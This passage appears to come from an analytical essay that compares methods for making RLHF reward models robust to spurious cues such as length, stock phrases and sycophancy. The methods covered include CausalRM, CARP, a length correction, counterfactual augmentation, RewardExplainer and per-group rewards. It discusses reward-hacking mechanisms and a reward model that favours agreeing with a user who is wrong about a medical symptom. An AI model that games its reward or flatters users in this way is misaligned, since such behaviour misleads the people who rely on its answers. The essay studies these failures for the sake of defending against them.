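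The objective doesn't guarantee that length and stock phrases end up in the non-causal code, as intended. If longer answers win 60% of the comparisons, length helps predict the rater's choice, so the objective favors keeping it in the causal code. The adversary adds to this effect, because the encoder is trained to remove anything predictive from the non-causal code. The objective therefore treats any cue that raters respond to as causal, whether or not they should. The paper acknowledges that recovering true causal mechanisms from preference data is an open problem in general, and its proof that the causal factor is recoverable depends on conditions about how the factors vary.

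CausalRM does better in practice than this argument suggests. In one experiment, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" opened 80% of the winning responses in the training data and 20% of the losing ones. When only one response in a pair had the phrase, that response therefore won 94% of the time. In the test data, the phrase was added to a random 30% of responses, so a reward model that always preferred the response with the phrase in such pairs would have lost about 9 points of accuracy. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points and CausalRM lost 1.7.

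It is unclear why CausalRM ignored a cue that its objective rewards. The simplest explanation is that the limit on the causal code kept the phrase out, but then removing that limit should have let it back in, and doing so lowered performance by only 0.5 points. Removing the limit on the non-causal code lowered it by 6.7 points, and removing the adversary lowered it by 3.3. One unexplained success with a planted phrase is fairly weak evidence that CausalRM would also ignore a cue that nobody planted.

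The mathematical results are the strongest. After reinforcement learning, the policy trained with CausalRM got 74.0% of final answers right on the two main benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. On five other benchmarks, the figures were 89.6% and 83.1%. These answers can be checked, so the scores don't depend on a judge's taste. But each training pair consists of a correct solution and an incorrect one, so the labels contain no rater bias that CausalRM could mistake for quality.

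The labels in the dialogue data are people's choices, which can hide a reward model's errors. If raters liked an agreeable tone, a reward model that mistook it for quality would predict their held-out choices better. TruthfulQA is a better check because its labels come from verified answers. CausalRM scored 66.2% on it, compared with 58.5% for the ordinary model. In another of the paper's tests, changing the final answer in mathematical solutions moved CausalRM's reward more than the baselines' rewards. A developer could run the same test on the sentence of doubt in the abdominal-pain answer, but would first have to think of stated uncertainty as something to test.

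### CARP: guessing the question from the answer

Lu and colleagues' method, CARP, measures how well the prompt can be guessed from a response, a signal that doesn't come from raters. The method assumes that a good response reflects what the prompt asked for. Lu and colleagues trained a linear decoder on 20,000 prompts, with four responses each, to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from that of a response. The features that the four responses share should reflect the prompt, while differences in padding or tone should average out. The decoder's squared error, $s(x,y)$, is low when the response reveals the prompt well.

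CARP adds $k(s_w - s_l)$ to the score gap in the Bradley-Terry loss, where $k$ sets the strength of the signal. With unlimited flexibility, the learned reward would then be

$$r_{\text{CARP}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - k\,s(x,y),$$

which is the ordinary reward minus a penalty for responses that say little about their prompt.

Instead of using an attribute list, CARP assumes that artifacts are independent of the prompt. RRM assumes much the same, so both can mistake qualities such as courtesy for artifacts. CARP may also overrate responses that merely restate the question, since they should be easy to trace back to it.

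Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on 300 preferred responses and rewrites of them that were either longer or more sycophantic. The original had the lower error 87.7% of the time. But when they compared preferred responses with rejected ones, the preferred response had the lower error only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. They think this suggests that the decoder supplies information that preference labels lack.

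The mathematics pairs support a less favorable reading. The figure there was 47%, so the signal cannot distinguish better solutions from worse ones, presumably because a wrong solution is about the same problem as a right one. Lu and colleagues say that the signal may reward responses that are on topic but false, and that they leave factual accuracy to the preference labels. But accuracy is perhaps the least controversial causal attribute, and a signal that misses it can't measure quality in general.

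CARP still improved the reward model. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent, with the overall figure weighted by the number of questions.

| Base model | Method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Plain | 97.8 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 66.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RRM | 96.4 | 57.2 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CARP | 96.9 | 59.0 | 79.1 | 71.6 | 74.5 |
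| Gemma-2-9B | Plain | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | CARP | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 |

Reasoning improved by 7 points on the larger model even though the decoder can't identify a better solution. Judging by the other tests, my best guess is that CARP weakens competing cues. When Lu and colleagues compared long and short rewrites of the same response, the reward model's accuracy rose from 24.6% to 48.0%, close to the 50% expected if length had no effect. The comparison with RRM is loose because they had to adapt RRM's ties to a different loss.

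The assumption fails on safety prompts. A good answer to a dangerous request departs from what the prompt asked for, so CARP penalizes refusals. Lu and colleagues switched the signal off for roughly the most extreme 7% of training pairs, but safety accuracy still fell by 1.5 points on the larger model and 4.2 on the smaller one. CARP might also discourage the sentence "I can't diagnose this from a description", because it would fit thousands of medical questions and so does little to identify any one of them. RewardBench's safety category exposed the penalty on refusals, but the benchmark has no category that would reveal this second problem.

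### A length correction that always finds zero

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* simulates a case in which length has no effect on preference. The result seems to show that a statistical correction can be used to determine from the data whether length matters. The simulated reward model takes as input the response's length and a noisy measure of its content. Because the measure is noisy, ordinary regression uses length as a second clue to content and gives it a weight of about 0.53. The correction first subtracts the part of the preference and of the content measure that length predicts, then relates what remains of the two. The corrected reward gives length a weight near zero, so padding a response barely changes its reward.

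As described, though, the correction would produce the same reward even if people did value length. In an invented version, the hidden engagement variable and the separate noise in content, length and measurement all have a variance of 1. If preference $Y$ depends on content $C$ alone, as $Y = 2C + \varepsilon$, regression gives measured content a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. If people also value length $L$, so that $Y = 2C + L + \varepsilon$, the weights are 1.2 and 1.4. Partialling out length leaves a reward of 1.2 times measured content in both cases. This protects the reward from padding in the first case, but in the second it leaves out something people want.

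Suppose instead that the content measure in the first case were perfect, and people really did value content at 1.2 and length at 0.4. If every variable is normally distributed and the noise has the right variance, measured content, length and preference would have exactly the same joint distribution as before. No analysis of those three quantities could distinguish the two cases, however much data there is. Liu and colleagues proved the same kind of ambiguity for comparisons.

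The simulation shows that the correction works for someone who already knows that length is spurious. More generally, the paper requires the causal structure to come from domain knowledge or a separate discovery process before any adjustment. It also mentions randomly assigned templates that fix a response's format independently of its content. Such an experiment would add evidence, because if readers kept choosing the longer format, that would show that length affects their choices.

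### Counterfactuals for every factor

In Joshi and He's linear model, an unedited feature loses its weight because it looks like a spurious one, which suggests another remedy: a designer could vary every feature. Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, did something like this with images. In one of their training sets, the digit, its color and the background color took a fixed combination 95% of the time, and the digits 0 to 4 were always thin. For each pair of correlated factors, they trained a network to change one and preserve the other, then added the new images to the training data.

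A classifier trained on the original data correctly labeled 43.3% of test images without these correlations, and one trained with the added images correctly labeled 92.4%. The gain on photographs was smaller. Men with blond hair are rare in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Accuracy at recognizing their hair color rose from 70.6% to 79.6% after Reddy and colleagues added 10,000 generated images of such men.

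They had the true factors for every image, but nobody has a complete set for a chatbot's answers. Their causal diagram also relies on the assumption that the factors don't influence one another. That holds for a digit's color and thickness, but adding detail to an answer makes it longer.

Even with a complete set of factors, the developer of a reward model would still need to label the edited examples. An image of a red 7 keeps its label when someone turns it blue, but removing a sentence of doubt from a medical answer doesn't by itself determine which version is better. Instead of relying on the list to decide, a developer could vary many attributes, including doubtful ones, and ask people to compare the versions without telling them what had changed. With 400 judgments per attribute, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 58% from an even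 split. Ten attributes would take 4,000 judgments. Unlike the methods above, this could show that a listed attribute doesn't affect people's preferences, or that an unlisted one does.

### Searching a trained reward model for biases

An automated search can find candidate attributes to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations of why a reward model scored one response above another, then filters them with counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, it found six possible reward-hacking mechanisms, which are features that may make a response look more complete, professional or credible without improving it. Training on data built to counter these features improved three reward models on two tests of bias and mostly preserved their general performance.

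A search like this can expose a falsely included attribute. If a developer ran it before and after adding Crome's causal pairs, any new mechanism would probably have come from the list or the edits. Fifty pairs is a small sample, since a mechanism that shows up in 2% of pairs has about a one in three chance of being absent from all of them. Someone also has to decide whether each mechanism is a bias or a virtue, which can depend on the task. For example, a reader may have good reason to want a cover letter to look professional, but favoring a wrong diagnosis because it looks professional is a bias.

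Attributes that the reward model wrongly ignores are harder to find this way, because the explanations cover only what raised a score. If Crome's ties had trained the reward model to ignore stated uncertainty, the search could list every mechanism that raised scores without revealing the omission.

*BiasReducer* (2026) adapts its corrections to each new dataset, but it corrects only for predefined attributes, such as length and confidence, and doesn't search for new ones. It learns internal representations of these attributes, identifies which matter most for the dataset, and edits the reward model's final layer to reduce their influence. This is more flexible than applying one fixed correction everywhere, and it avoids retraining. Including confidence is questionable, though, because both of Crome's oracles had listed it as a virtue for one reasoning question. The two methods would push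 a reward model in opposite directions on that question, and neither includes a way to determine which is right.

### Revising the list and reviewing disagreements

A developer can also revise the list during training. This is easiest when a rubric is itself the reward. At regular intervals, a judge that does not see the rubric compares the policy's current responses with earlier ones. If the judge often prefers a response that the rubric scores lower, the developer looks into why and adds or removes a criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policies would have produced many such cases, since judges without the rubric preferred the original model's responses.

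Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory supports updating the proxy in this way, and their recommendation example suggests how soon the update has to happen. With the starting values used earlier, total utility peaks at 20. If the developer notices the neglected attributes when the listed ones have reached 6 each, the total is 19.5, and at 7 each it is 16.0. A late revision can still correct the reward, but the policy will have had more time to learn to sacrifice the neglected attributes for the listed ones.

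Revising the list fails if the judge overlooks the same attributes that the list omits, as another language model may. This is the reason to have people judge pairs afresh and review those where they disagree with the reward model.

Most of these disagreements will be unrelated to the list. Crome agrees with about three quarters of held-out comparisons, and much of the remaining quarter may be noise or division among raters. But pairs affected by errors in the list should be overrepresented among the disagreements. In the theory section's example, the wrong list makes the reward model prefer an extra unit of length to a unit of stated uncertainty. Reviewers who choose like the original raters would disagree with the model on 64% of pairs that present this choice, compared with 12% of pairs that differ only in accuracy. If 5% of all pairs present this choice and the rest differ only in accuracy,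 that 5% accounts for about 22% of the disagreements. A reviewer who reads a hundred disagreements has a good chance of noticing the pattern.

The pairs should come from the policy's own high-scoring responses, where optimization has already concentrated the reward model's mistakes. Reviewers should also record their reasons, because their choices alone don't show whether the list lacks an attribute, the edits went wrong, or the base model misread the answer.

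### A separate reward for each group

None of this gives a contested attribute a single right weight, and one option is to stop looking for one. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range can signal hidden disagreement. If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, the reward model can instead learn a separate score for each group.

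In the earlier example of people divided 60 to 40 in favor of stated uncertainty, the two groups' weights are 2.20 and −2.20. The opposite signs show that the groups disagree about the attribute, which is not visible in the pooled weight of 0.32. But separate scores do not prevent errors caused by using the same attribute list for both groups. If Crome added as many causal pairs to each group's data as there were original comparisons, the win rate of stated uncertainty in the minority's data would rise from 10% to 55%, and its weight from −2.20 to 0.20. The minority's reward model would then favor the answer that the minority dislikes. Each group would need its own list, or the developer would have to leave contested attributes off.

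The developer must then choose whose reward to use. Averaging the two scores by group size gives stated uncertainty a weight of 0.44, so the policy includes it. The developer could instead maximize the score of whichever group is worse off, but the result then depends on which answer is the zero point for both groups. If it is the answer without the caveat, adding the caveat leaves the minority at −2.20, so the policy omits it. If it is the answer with the caveat, omitting the caveat leaves the majority at −2.20, so the policy includes it. Comparisons can't settle which zero point is correct, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on gaps between scores. They also can't settle how large one group's gaps are relative to the other's, since a larger weight may mean only that a group's members choose more consistently.

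Letting each user's group determine the reward avoids that comparison, but the system has to know which group the user belongs to. Guessing the group from how someone writes is risky because there is evidence that speakers of African American Language may not want a chatbot to answer in that dialect. Asking users is more reliable for a preference such as how much detail to give. It works less well for sycophancy, because a user who asks for agreement would get a reward model that favors agreement even when the user is wrong about a medical symptom, such as pain in their side.
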